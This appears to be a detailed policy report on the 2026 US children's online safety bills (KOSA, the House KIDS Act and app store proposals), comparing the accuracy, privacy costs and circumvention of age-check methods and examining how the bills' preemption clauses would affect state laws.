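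Paul's objection could delay KOSA but not defeat it. The bill has 75 cosponsors, and ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, though Senate leaders would have to set aside the floor time. But the Senate had already left Washington until after the midterm elections. The bill faced a harder obstacle in the House, which in June had passed a version of KOSA without the duty of care. Blackburn told the committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" that version.

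## The House's rival package, the KIDS Act

The House passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, on June 29, 2026, three weeks after the White House talks became public. It includes the version of KOSA that Blackburn rejected. The Act combines 14 proposals, according to *House Advances Bipartisan Kids' Online Safety Bill, But Senate Showdown Looms*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. It would require age checks only on pornography sites. Many of its other rules would apply only when a company knows, or should have known, that a user is a minor.

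### From a party-line vote to a bipartisan deal

Representative Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, won his committee's approval of an earlier version of the bill on March 5 by 28 votes to 24. Every Democrat voted no, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *KIDS Act Passes Energy and Commerce along Partisan Lines, COPPA 2.0 Postponed* (2026) reported that the two parties had negotiated until the previous Friday, but the talks failed over preemption and the duty of care. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, said the Republican bills would leave children and parents "worse off than they are today" (Tech Policy Press' *House GOP Moves Ahead with Kids Online Safety Package as Democrats Balk*).

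Guthrie and Pallone released a compromise on June 22. The March text had preempted state laws on similar subjects, and it protected minors only if a company actually knew their age or willfully disregarded it (Bernard 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). The compromise let states go further and, for most of the Act, changed the test to "know or should have known". It also added a registry of data brokers and COPPA 2.0, an update of the federal children's privacy law.

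A further revision appeared on June 26, three days before the vote. Among other changes, it removed a requirement for verifiable parental consent for safeguards and parental tools, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). As a result, platforms would probably not have to establish who a teenager's parents were.

House leaders used a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority of those voting. The bill passed 267 to 117, eleven votes more than it needed, and 47 members did not vote.

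### What the House left out

The Act explicitly states that its section on harms to minors does not "impose a duty of care" on platforms. Instead, a platform would need "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address four kinds of harm: severe threats of violence; sexual exploitation; drugs, alcohol, tobacco and gambling; and financial harm from deception. Gus Bilirakis, the Florida Republican who sponsored the House's KOSA, told the House that the Act also addressed eating disorders and self-harm content, but neither is among the four listed harms.

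The App Store Accountability Act was never in the package, and Guthrie and Pallone did not add it in June. Some Democrats had attacked it as a handout to Meta, so adding it might well have lost them the deal.

### Where the Act depends on age

The text in the Congressional Record sets different age limits and tests for different services:

| Service | Protected ages | When the duties apply | Age check |
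|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography sites | Under 18 | To every user | Required |
| Social media (KOSA) | Under 17 | Company knows or should have known | Not required, but encouraged |
| Online games | Under 17 | Company knows or should have known | Not required, but hard to avoid |
| AI chatbots | Under 17 | Company knows or should have known | Not required, and easy to avoid |
| Commercial sites and apps that collect personal data (COPPA 2.0) | Under 18, with a parent's consent needed under 14 | Service is directed to children, or company knows or should have known | Not required, but encouraged |
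| Market research by social media platforms | Under 17 | Actual knowledge or willful disregard | Not required |
| Data brokers | Under 18 | Actual knowledge or willful disregard | Not required |

The judgments in the last column about what the Act encourages are inferences from the duties, not statements in the text.

A large social network would face several of these age limits at once. KOSA would treat a 13-year-old as a teen and give her controls over her own messages, but COPPA 2.0 would treat her as a child and require a parent's consent before the network collected her data. KOSA would not protect a 17-year-old, but he would keep his privacy rights. To follow every rule exactly, a company would need to know whether a user was under 13, 14, 17 or 18.

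As with the Senate's KOSA, a company could instead give everyone the protections meant for minors. This would be much more practical for some services than for others.

The chatbot part of the Act, called the SAFE BOTs Act, would be fairly easy to comply with. A chatbot would have to tell minors that it is an AI and give them crisis resources if they bring up suicide. It would have to suggest a break after three hours of continuous conversation, and it could not claim to be a licensed professional. Most adults would not mind these rules. The AI disclosure is due at the start of a user's first conversation, before the company has any behavior from which to estimate the user's age, so the simplest course would be to show it to everyone. The company would also need policies on sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs.

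Games are a harder case because a company would need some way to tell minors from adults. A game would have to limit a minor's communication with other players by default, and only a parent could loosen the setting. The company could hardly require adults to get a parent's permission, but if it let every player change the setting, it would break the rule for any player it should have known was a minor.

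The duty applies to whoever runs the "digital storefront" or gaming platform that offers an online game. That clearly covers console networks and might also cover Apple's and Google's app stores. If so, the package gives those stores a reason to find out which of their users are minors, even though the House left out the app store bill.

COPPA 2.0 would affect far more companies, because it would apply to almost any commercial site or app that collects personal data. It would ban advertising targeted at individual minors. A newspaper could comply by showing every reader ads based on the article instead of personal data. A company that earns much more from targeted ads would have a reason to work out which users are adults.

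The Act would also have the Commerce Department set up a partnership to publish a playbook of best practices, including "age verification, assurance, and estimation techniques". Companies would not have to follow the playbook, but a court deciding what a company should have known might ask why it ignored a method the government recommended. The playbook could appear as late as three years after enactment, two years after most of the duties would take effect.

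### Would Americans have to prove their age to get online?

EFF campaigned against the bill under slogans such as "no online age checkpoints" and wrote after the vote that it "will lead to mandatory age checks". The bill's text doesn't support that claim if it means people would have to prove their age to get online, because no provision requires a check before someone opens a browser, sends an email or joins a social network.

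The KOSA part contains the Senate bill's disclaimer of any duty to add "age verification functionality", and COPPA 2.0 has a nearly identical clause. The clause covering the whole Act, which pornography sites might try to use, also rules out any duty to collect age information "not already collected in the normal course of business".

The sponsors read the Act the same way. A one-page summary from Rep. Brett Guthrie's office, *H.R. 7757, The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act*, mentions age verification only for pornography sites. Bernard also concluded that only the pornography provisions appeared to require age verification.

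EFF's analysis is more careful than its slogans. Joe Mullin, the EFF analyst quoted earlier criticizing KOSA's disclaimer, conceded in EFF's critique that the KOSA part "technically" doesn't require age verification. His argument rests on the words "should have known". A platform that treats a 16-year-old as an adult would find out only afterward, from a regulator or a court, whether it should have known the user was a minor. He argued that the platform would collect evidence of age in advance to protect itself.

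Neutral lawyers at the Congressional Research Service read those words in a similar way. A court would probably ask what "a reasonably diligent person would have learned", according to their report *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). That could be a stricter test than the Senate's, which counts knowledge implied by the circumstances. The House bill also doesn't order the FTC to publish guidance on the test. *The KIDS Act Is Not All Right*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also predicted that the disclaimer would make no difference in practice.

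But a court would have to read "should have known" together with the clause on collecting age information, which EFF's critique doesn't discuss. In the case of Owen, the 14-year-old whose friends wished him a happy birthday on a photo-sharing app, the FTC could plausibly fault the company for ignoring posts already on its servers. It would have a much weaker case that the company should have asked for his passport. Together, the two clauses favor software that estimates age from data a company already has.

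EFF counts that as an age check too. It has some reason to, because adults the software misjudges, like the teacher at Owen's school, may still have to prove their age.

The sponsors are therefore right about what the Act would require. EFF's prediction is persuasive for games and for large social networks that earn money from targeted ads, because treating everyone as a minor would be expensive for them. It is weak for chatbots. EFF wrote that a service "can't offer certain chatbot features" to users it should know are minors, but the only thing the Act flatly forbids is a false claim to be a licensed professional, which a company can remove for all users without checking ages.

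EFF also warned that platforms would remove lawful discussion of addiction or drinking to show that they were addressing those harms. The text protects a minor's access to information about preventing those harms, but a cautious company might still delete a 15-year-old's post about a friend who drinks too much. EFF also feared pressure on encrypted messages. The text that passed says nothing in the Act requires a company to decrypt messages or prevents it from encrypting them, which addresses much of that concern.

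### How it compares with the June package

The comparison below assumes that the June package would have combined the App Store Accountability Act with the Senate's KOSA, as most accounts suggest.

| Question | KIDS Act | June package, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Who must check ages? | Pornography sites | App stores |
| Who is liable for a faulty check? | The site, even if it hires an outside firm | The store, while a developer that relies on its signal in good faith has some protection |
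| What must social media companies do? | Have reasonable policies on four kinds of harm | Meet a duty of care covering more harms, including eating disorders and depression |
| What must stand-alone chatbots do? | Give known minors disclosures, crisis resources and break reminders | Nothing specific, unless negotiators added the GUARD Act |
| What happens to stronger state laws? | They survive | Some would fall |

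The June package would have required Maya, the 14-year-old who wants a companion app, to get her mother's permission to download it. The KIDS Act would let her download it without permission and, at 14, consent to its data collection herself. If the company should have known her age, the character would have to admit to being an AI and could not pose as a licensed therapist, but it could still tell her that it missed her. The company would also need a policy on "sexual exploitation and abuse", which the Act defines by reference to federal crimes such as enticement and child pornography. That definition might not cover written sexual role-play, and the Act's pornography provisions don't cover it either.

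Even these duties might not apply to a chatbot inside a social network. The Act does not treat a company as a chatbot provider merely because its service has a chat function "incidental" to its main purpose.

### The Senate sponsors' objections and the House's reasons

Blackburn and Blumenthal rejected the bill on the day it passed. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (Office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, 2026) called the bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" and said that without the duty of care, companies would keep using children "as profit centers".

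Blumenthal and Cantwell had already complained that the House's KOSA covered fewer platforms than the Senate's, according to *Democratic Senators Oppose 'Weak' House Kids Online Safety Act* (Casper, 2026). The bill's text supports their complaint. It covers only services that meet five conditions, including having user-generated content as their primary purpose and using personal data for ads, marketing or recommendations. Some of the messaging apps and video services in the Senate bill would therefore fall outside the House's.

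Cantwell also said the bill's preemption language would have prevented landmark lawsuits against social media companies in California, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Her objection is hard to reconcile with the text that passed, which expressly preserves state tort and product liability law. Pallone told the House that he intended such suits to continue, including those based on a duty of care.

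Guthrie defended the bill as "a workable compromise". Trahan, who also wanted a stronger bill, said she refused to make families wait for a perfect one. She added that its protections were not "written to be struck down in court", apparently referring to the First Amendment objections to the duty of care. Fifteen children's and medical groups supported the package, according to Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026). Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and pediatrician, urged colleagues to vote for it but hoped negotiations with the Senate would restore the duty of care.

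NetChoice called the House text "a real effort to improve" on the Senate's, but still thought it unconstitutional.

Zweifel-Keegan writes in *Unpacking the scope of the KIDS Act* that House leaders expected the White House to support the bill, possibly in exchange for their later support for preempting state AI laws. Blumenthal, who feared something similar, told reporters that Congress had to keep the White House from "forming an alliance with big tech".

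## How well age checks work and what they cost users

Together, the bills in the June talks and the House's KIDS Act would accept five broad types of age check: identity documents, estimates from a face, inference from behavior, a parent's statement, and digital credentials that reveal only an age band. The best published data on error rates is for facial age estimation, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested it on millions of photographs. There is much less evidence on the other methods.

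### Identity documents

To prove their age online with an identity document, a person photographs a driver's license or passport, and software reads the date of birth and looks for signs of tampering. In a stricter check, the person also takes a selfie, which face recognition software compares with the photo on the document. They may have to turn their head to show that they aren't holding up a picture.

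The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British testing company, ran a large trial of age checks for the Australian government in 2025. Its *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C* calls verification against a known date of birth a "high-assurance method". The birth date on a genuine license is exact, so most errors come from borrowed or forged licenses. A boy who uploads his older brother's license passes any check that doesn't require a selfie, and a good forgery might pass even with one.

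This method also creates the most sensitive records: a name, an address, a document number and a face, possibly alongside the name of the site the person wanted to visit. Some adults can't use it. University of Maryland researchers estimated in 2024 that nearly 21 million voting-age US citizens had no current driver's license, so they couldn't pass a check that accepts only licenses. The researchers also estimated that about 2.6 million had no current government photo ID, so they couldn't pass a check that also accepts passports. Neither estimate includes noncitizens.

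### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation needs no document. A model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates a user's age from a selfie. Unlike face recognition, which compares two images to identify someone, this method needs only one image and can discard it immediately.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) describes NIST's ongoing test of this software. Developers submit algorithms, and NIST runs them on about 11 million photos from four government collections: US visa applications in Mexico, interviews at US immigration offices, arrests, and border crossings. NIST says the visa collection alone holds 6.2 million photos. The August 2025 edition covers 33 algorithms. Unless otherwise stated, the figures below are that edition's results for the immigration office photos.

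For people aged 18 to 24, the best algorithm's age estimates were off by an average of 2.2 years and the worst's by 5.9. The best average error on the visa photos fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 a decade later, but an algorithm that is typically off by two or three years can't reliably separate a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old.

Services therefore set a higher "challenge age". With a challenge age of 25, anyone who looks younger than 25 has to prove their age another way. At that setting, an algorithm from Regula Forensics wrongly passed 2.4% of 17-year-olds and 0.1% of 14-year-olds. The newest algorithm from Yoti, a British company, passed 6.7% and 1.0%. The weakest algorithm tested passed more than half of the 17-year-olds, so a law that permits "age estimation" without an accuracy standard allows very different levels of protection.

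The software has continued to improve since then. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that the developer Dermalog had the lowest false positive rate, 1.7%, at a challenge age of 25. The article gives no age group for that figure, so it can't be compared directly with the 2025 results.

Selfies would probably produce more errors than the immigration photos. Officials took the immigration photos against a plain background after subjects had removed their glasses, according to NIST's *cognitec_001* (2026), a results page for one algorithm. The border photos came from webcams, often with bad lighting and tilted heads, so they are closer to selfies a teenager would take at home. On the border photos, the average error for 18- to 24-year-olds rose from 2.2 to 2.6 years for Regula's algorithm and from 3.3 to 4.3 years for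 Yoti's.

The people in NIST's photos weren't trying to fool an age check, and the test excludes disguises, makeup and repeated attempts. Hanaoka and colleagues also ran the algorithms on a one-minute phone video of one of the researchers. His estimated age changed as he talked, smiled and frowned, and it tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. A 17-year-old with thick-rimmed glasses and unlimited attempts might pass considerably more often than the published rates suggest.

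### A service with 100,000 users

Suppose 10,000 minors, spread evenly across ages 14 to 17, and 90,000 adults, spread evenly across ages 18 to 71, try to enter a site for adults. These numbers are hypothetical, but the error rates come from NIST.

| Algorithm | Challenge age | Minors admitted | Adults sent to a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regula | 25 | About 100 | About 11,300 |
| Regula | 28 | About 25 | About 17,100 |
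| Yoti (newest) | 25 | About 330 | About 8,300 |
| Yoti (newest) | 28 | About 90 | About 13,700 |
| Weakest of the 33 | 25 | About 3,900 | About 4,300 |

Raising Regula's challenge age from 25 to 28 would keep out about 75 more minors and send nearly 6,000 more adults to a second check. Adults can still get in by passing that check, but if 5% of the 11,300 in the first row had no acceptable document or refused to show one, the site would lose about 570 of them. The 9,900 minors the face scan stopped would also reach the second check, and some would have a brother's license to show.

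The even spread of adult ages makes the burden look lighter than it would be on many services. At a challenge age of 25, Regula's algorithm did not pass 88% of 20-year-olds, who would then face the second check. On a companion app popular with college students, most users would have to upload an ID even after scanning their faces.

### Younger thresholds in the Australian trial

Most of the federal bills also depend on ages below 18, where estimation works much less well. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* says that Australia's trial assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors and concluded that age assurance was "practical and achievable". The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) covers age estimation. Testers tried the systems on school students and on "mystery shoppers" recruited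 to use them as ordinary customers would, and recorded how many people of each age got through.

| True age | Accepted as 13 or older | Accepted as 16 or older |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 63% | 25% (everyone under 13) |
| 13 | 76% | 38% |
| 14 | 90% | 59% |
| 15 | 94% | 73% |
| 16 | 99% | 86% |
| 17 | 99% | 91% |

Nearly three in four 15-year-olds passed as 16, while about one in seven 16-year-olds were wrongly rejected. Most 12-year-olds passed as 13. The figures for the 16 threshold somewhat overstate how well the technology works, because they leave out two providers for "consistent poor performance".

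The text of the trial's report is more favorable than its data. It gives the share of 16-year-olds wrongly rejected as 8.5%, but the table gives 13.9%. It also describes 11- and 12-year-olds as "reliably rejected" when the age threshold was 13, which is hard to reconcile with the 63% of 12-year-olds who passed.

The Age Check Certification Scheme replies that expecting age estimation to enforce an exact age is a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the technology. The trial recommends a buffer, such as admitting people to a service for over-16s only if they look at least 19, and sending those near the cutoff to another check. This works tolerably for adults, but few 16-year-olds look 19 and many have no ID, so the buffer would send most of them to a second check they might be unable to pass.

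The KIDS Act and the two app store texts set age thresholds at 13, 14, 16, 17 and 18. A face scan could help establish whether a user is at least 18. At the younger thresholds, it would need a backup check so often that a company might as well start with that check.

### Girls, birthplace and skin tone

With a challenge age of 25, 30 of the 33 algorithms in the NIST test wrongly passed girls aged 14 to 17 more often than boys of the same age. Yoti's newest algorithm passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys, and Regula's passed 1.2% and 0.3%.

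Hanaoka and colleagues use region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity instead of measuring skin tone, because the software may respond to many facial features besides color. Among 17-year-old girls, Regula's algorithm passed about 7% of those born in East Africa, 2% of those born in Eastern Europe and 1.3% of those born in East Asia. The margins of error are wide for groups this small, but most of the algorithms passed girls born in East Africa more often than those born in East Asia. Developers have been working on these gaps, and some had narrowed in the May 2026 results.

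The Australian trial measured skin tone on a six-point dermatological scale. The average error in estimating age was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin, 2.60 for the middle group and 3.01 for the darkest. According to the trial, these differences were acceptable under the "four-fifths rule", an American guideline for spotting discrimination in hiring, because no group's error was too far from the average.

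That is a weak test of fairness here, because the rule was designed to compare how often employers select people from different groups. For an age check, the comparable measure is how often it wrongly admits or turns away people from each group. The trial's report acknowledges that those rates should be examined next. It also reports more false positives among people with darker skin and says the trial tested too few Indigenous Australians to draw conclusions about them.

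The Guardian then reanalyzed the data and found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or Southeast Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis*. The software was more likely to classify young people from those groups as old enough and older people as too young.

### Behavior and a parent's word

When a company infers age from behavior, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT, most users don't have to upload anything, but the company may store an estimate of each user's age that the user never sees. The estimate can also be wrong when a parent and child share an account, because the account's history includes both people's activity.

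NIST tests only age estimates made from faces, and an outsider would find it hard to test behavioral inference without a platform's own data on users of known age. Vendors and platforms can therefore make claims that are hard to check. Some companies combine methods. According to the Australian trial, Instagram runs a facial age estimate when a user tries to change their birth date.

Parental attestation is reliable only if the person attesting is really the child's parent and answers honestly. A mother might enter 13 for her 12-year-old so the girl can join her friends' group chat. In its trial, the Age Check Certification Scheme rated confidence in parental controls, the category closest to parental attestation, as "low", compared with "medium" for facial estimation and "high" for government ID. The child reveals little, but the company gains a record linking an identified adult to the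 child.

Still, the method may suit young children better than the others, because a seven-year-old has no driver's license and her parents usually set up the device.

### Proving an age without a name

A privacy-preserving credential tries to keep the accuracy of an ID check and lose the identity. It works roughly like this:

1. An issuer that knows the person's birth date, such as a state licensing agency or a bank, puts a digitally signed statement in an app on her phone.
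2. A website asks whether she is over 18.
3. The app answers with proof that a trusted issuer signed the statement, and withholds her name and birth date.

The simplest version stores a signed "over 18" statement and shows only that. But if the app shows the same signature everywhere, two websites could compare records and recognize the same visitor. One solution is to issue the app a batch of single-use statements. Another is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that lets the app prove it holds a signed birth date at least 18 years in the past without revealing the date or the signature. The European Commission published a design for such an age verification app in July 2025 and began testing it with several member states.

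The cryptography protects users' privacy from the website. It does less when they first obtain proof of age, because the issuer still has to establish their birth date, and it doesn't help adults who have no documents. It also doesn't verify who is holding the phone. A teenager who knows his mother's passcode could use her proof of age unless the app requires her face or fingerprint each time.

The Australian trial advises against basing a reusable credential on a facial age estimate, because a stored "18+" usually carries no record of the software's confidence level, the buffer it used or the date of the scan. If a store accepted a face scan under the app store bills, every app on the phone would rely on that one uncertain estimate, perhaps for years.

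### What people did when the checks arrived

Laboratory error rates cover only people who take an age check, and many users avoid it. The best American evidence of this is *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), by David Lang and colleagues. The study compared Google searches in each state that had passed an age-verification law for pornography sites with searches in a weighted mix of states without one. Searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, fell by 51%, while searches for a large rival that didn't comply rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by about 24%.

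The comparison group makes it fairly convincing that the laws caused the change. But search data can't distinguish minors from adults or show whether a search led to a visit. Pornhub had also blocked users in most of these states instead of checking their ages, so part of the fall was due to the site's withdrawal.

The United Kingdom began requiring pornography sites and some other services to check ages on July 25, 2025. Proton VPN reported that its hourly sign-ups there rose by more than 1,400% within hours. According to Ofcom, the regulator, daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before the rules to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 in November.

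These are before-and-after counts with no comparison group, although the timing leaves little doubt about the cause. They also don't separate children from adults, and many of the new VPN users were presumably adults who didn't want to show a pornography site their face or passport. Pornhub's owner said its British traffic had fallen by 77%, but the company opposes site-level checks, and its figure would miss British visitors whose VPNs made them appear to be in another country.

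Australia went further on December 10, 2025, when it began requiring major social media platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. That is more than the number of Australians aged 8 to 15, so the total must include duplicate accounts, dormant accounts or accounts belonging to older people. The total is evidence that the platforms acted, but it doesn't measure how many children opened new accounts with a false age, moved to apps the requirement doesn't cover or watched without logging in. Surveying the same children repeatedly would give better evidence of how their use changed.

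In *Laws to Protect Children* (2026), a set of slides on the FTC's website, privacy advocates suggest that children look for workarounds less when being honest about their age brings "better treatment instead of exclusion". They offer no data, but the idea is plausible, because a 15-year-old has more reason to lie to a service that would ban him than to one that would turn off autoplay.

### When the records leak

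In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers had accessed a contractor's customer support system. They may have obtained photos of government IDs from about 70,000 users, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. A face scan that deletes the selfie leaves little to steal, but people whose age it gets wrong must send in a license, and those documents then collect in a support queue. In the example above, about 11,300 adults would have to go through that second check.

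In July 2025, Tea, an app where women share warnings about men they have dated, exposed about 13,000 selfies and ID photos that users had submitted to verify their accounts. Tea was checking that its users were women, not how old they were, but it said it had kept the data to meet law enforcement requirements. The GUARD Act and the Senate's SCREEN Act would both let companies keep some age-check data to show that they had complied, which can leave users' data in storage long after the check is over.

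Deleting data promptly is the best protection, and most vendors of age estimation in the Australian trial promised to delete images after use. But those promises don't cover data kept by the website, its contractor or its support staff.

### The FTC's offer to companies

COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, used to give companies a reason not to check ages. A child's selfie is personal data, so a site that used selfies to check ages without parental consent could break the law if a user turned out to be 11.

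In its *COPPA* policy statement, which commissioners approved 2–0 in February 2026, the FTC promises not to enforce its COPPA rule against a company that collects data without parental consent solely to determine a user's age. The promise covers age checks that use documents, estimates or inference. It applies to general-audience services and those partly aimed at children, but services aimed mainly at children must still treat every user as a child.

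To qualify, a company must:

- use the data for nothing except determining age, and delete it promptly afterward;
- share it only with firms that it has reason to think can protect it, and that promise in writing to do the same;
- describe the collection in its privacy policy and keep the data reasonably secure;
- take reasonable steps to find a method likely to give "reasonably accurate results".

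A company must also follow the rest of the COPPA rule. Because it doesn't know who is under 13 until it has checked, it would in practice have to apply these conditions to everyone, so adults would get some protection too. But the statement sets no deadline in days for deleting data and doesn't define "reasonably accurate" with an error rate. Judging by the Australian results, face scans might not be accurate enough at the 13 threshold to meet a strict reading of that phrase.

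The promise binds only the FTC, but state attorneys general can also sue under COPPA. A general-audience site that checks ages still gains the actual knowledge that triggers COPPA's other duties. A commentator quoted in IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices* said this "puts companies in a bind", because following the agency's advice exposes any weakness in their handling of children's data. The FTC said it planned to review the COPPA rule to address age checks. Its policy statement will remain in effect until the agency withdraws it or finishes amending the rule on that point.

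## What would happen to existing state laws

The FTC's policy statement does not change state laws. Congress would have to pass a statute to displace them, and its effect would depend on how its preemption clause is worded. The June package's clause is not public, but the bills behind the package contain several, and people who followed the talks gave three different accounts of what the package would do.

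### How courts read preemption clauses

A preemption clause describes the state laws that a federal law displaces, and a savings clause usually follows, listing the laws that survive. In 2016 the Supreme Court held that judges should read an express preemption clause for its plain meaning, without presuming that Congress wanted to preserve state law. The choice between "related to", "covering" and "conflicts with" can therefore decide whether a state law survives.

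"Related to" is the broadest of the three. When Congress deregulated airlines in 1978, it barred states from enforcing laws "relating to rates, routes, or services". State attorneys general tried to use ordinary consumer protection laws against misleading fare advertisements, but the Supreme Court blocked them in *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992). It held that a state law relates to fares if it has a "connection with or reference to" them, even if legislators weren't thinking of airlines when they passed it. States could still enforce laws with only a "tenuous, remote, or peripheral" effect on fares. Three years later, in a case about hospital charges, the Court conceded that such words have no natural limit if taken literally, so judges now look for one in the statute's purpose.

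"Covering" is narrower. Under the federal railroad safety law, a state may regulate until the federal government adopts a rule "covering the subject matter" of the state's requirement. In *CSX Transportation v. Easterwood* (1993), the Supreme Court said that federal rules cover a subject only if they "substantially subsume" it. A widow had sued after a train killed her husband at a crossing in Georgia, arguing that the train was going too fast and that the crossing lacked proper warning devices. The Court rejected the speed claim because federal rules set a speed limit for that track and the train had kept to it. It let the claim about warning devices continue because federal rules hadn't settled what that crossing needed.

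The wording "conflicts with" usually displaces the fewest state laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, a state law conflicts with a federal one if obeying both is a "physical impossibility", or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. For example, the KIDS Act would probably displace a state law that barred game companies from limiting any user's purchases, but probably not one that gave parents more controls than the Act requires.

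The second test can apply more broadly than that example suggests. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a crash sued Honda for selling a car without a driver's airbag. Honda could have installed one without breaking any federal rule, but federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. Five of the nine justices held that a state duty to install airbags would defeat that plan, even though Congress had written a savings clause for lawsuits of this kind.

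### Three accounts of the June package

Blackburn's spokesperson, Audrey Cook, described subject-matter preemption, which would bar states only from legislating on "the same subject matter" as the package. Her phrase is close to the wording of the railroad law, so *Easterwood* would be the natural precedent. A state law on age checks in app stores would be preempted. A state law requiring app stores to put a warning on every download page might survive, because a federal age check doesn't cover warnings.

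Mitchell paraphrased Blackburn slightly differently, as limiting preemption to matters "related to" the children's safety bills. If the clause itself had used those words, the warning law would have been more likely to be preempted, because *Morales* would have been the precedent.

The people who described the White House meeting to Mitchell reported a second, broader preemption clause that covered state social media protections and state GUARD Acts. Such a clause would apply whether or not federal law covers the same subjects, because Congress can displace a state rule without replacing it, as it did with airline fares.

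Thayer, writing in July from public reporting, thought that the White House and Blackburn were exploring conflict preemption. That is hard to reconcile with Cook's wording. It would also have been odd for the White House to bargain for conflict preemption, because under the Constitution federal law overrides conflicting state law even without a preemption clause.

Cook's account is the best evidence of what Blackburn wanted, because Cook spoke on the record for the senator, who was leading the negotiation. The attendees' account may be better evidence of what some officials wanted. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, told Mitchell that some people in the White House were still pushing for a "maximalist approach".

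### The clauses in the bills

| Bill | State laws it would displace | State laws it would save |
|---|---|---|
| App Store Accountability Act, Senate text of 2025 | Any law "related to the provisions of this Act" | Contract and tort law |
| SCREEN Act, as part of the KIDS Act in March 2026 | Laws requiring the sites it covers to check ages | Contract, tort and product liability law; criminal penalties; general consumer protection law |
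| GUARD Act, both Senate versions | None expressly | Laws "at least as protective" of chatbot users |
| Kids Online Safety Act, Senate text of 2025 | Laws that conflict with it | Laws giving "greater protection to minors" |
| KIDS Act, as the House passed it | Laws that conflict with it | Laws giving "greater protection to minors"; contract, tort and product liability law |

Lee's app store bill has the broadest preemption clause. The U.S. Senate text uses the "related to" wording from the airline law, so it may well reach further than the "subject matter" preemption that Cook described. It would plainly preempt laws like those in Texas and Utah. An app store might also use the clause to challenge a state rule on app age ratings or on refunds for children's purchases, since the bill covers both ratings and in-app purchases.

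The House had used similar wording in its December 2025 version of KOSA. *Congress takes aim at online harms* (2025), an opinion piece in The Blaze, reported that the bill barred state rules on anything that "relates" to it, and argued that this would nullify existing and future state efforts to protect children online. That is probably too strong, since a law on pornography sites has little to do with KOSA, but most state laws on social media design would have been at risk.

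The SCREEN Act's clause on state laws changed quickly in the House. The March committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would have displaced state age verification mandates only for sites the federal bill covered. Kansas, whose law applies once a quarter of a site's material is sexual, could no longer have enforced it against sites above the federal threshold of about a third, but could still have enforced it against sites between the two thresholds.

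By June 22, the clause displaced only conflicting state laws. That version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also expressly preserved state privacy and data security laws that protect "minors or adults". The bill that passed a week later has one general clause for the whole Act and no separate protection for adults' privacy. The change probably matters little, because a site can obey both a federal limit on keeping age-check data and a stricter state ban.

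Free Speech Coalition's *KIDS Act (H.R. 7757)* (2026) describes the package as preempting "all US state age verification laws". That roughly fits the March text but not the text that passed. That version, printed in the Congressional Record, would let a state enact or enforce any rule that protects minors more than the Act does. Pallone called the Act "a floor, not a ceiling". It would also rewrite COPPA's preemption clause along the same lines.

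The 2025 text of the Senate's KOSA, published by the legislation-tracking site Bill Sponsor, takes nearly the same approach but lacks the House bill's express protection for contract, tort and product liability suits. In August 2026 the Congressional Research Service did not list preemption among the main differences between the House's KOSA and the amended Senate bill, so the committee's substitute probably kept the 2025 approach.

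The GUARD Act's clause on state laws could be hard to apply, because the U.S. Senate text protects those that are "at least as protective of users" without explaining how to compare laws that protect users in different ways. California's SB 243 lets minors use companion chatbots, which the GUARD Act would forbid, but it requires break reminders and lets injured users sue. Even if a court thought SB 243 was weaker overall, the law would probably still stand, because the GUARD Act doesn't expressly displace weaker laws. A company could bar minors and obey most of the California rules for adults.

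According to Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, Blackburn's own March draft preserved any state child safety law that protected minors more than the draft did. Cook's wording in June did not include that exception. If the package dropped it, Blackburn made a large concession in three months.

If Lee's bill and the Senate's KOSA had been combined with their preemption clauses unchanged, states would have lost their app store laws but kept their stricter social media laws and nearly all their AI laws. The NO FAKES Act might have displaced some state rules on digital replicas. Because the administration's main aim was to preempt state AI laws, the negotiators would have needed a separate clause that reached further. That clause has not been published, and it would have determined most of the effects discussed below.

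### What the White House had told the states

The December 2025 executive order had exempted state child safety laws, and the White House seemed to do the same in its March 2026 recommendations. It asked Congress to let states enforce "laws of general applicability", including "particular laws to protect children".

The March wording protects less than it seems to. Kraus pointed out that lawyers sometimes use "general applicability" to describe laws that don't single out an activity or technology. On that reading, a state could apply its ban on child sexual abuse material to AI-generated images but could lose a law written specifically for companion chatbots. The White House gave the same example of abuse material elsewhere in the document, which supports the narrow reading.

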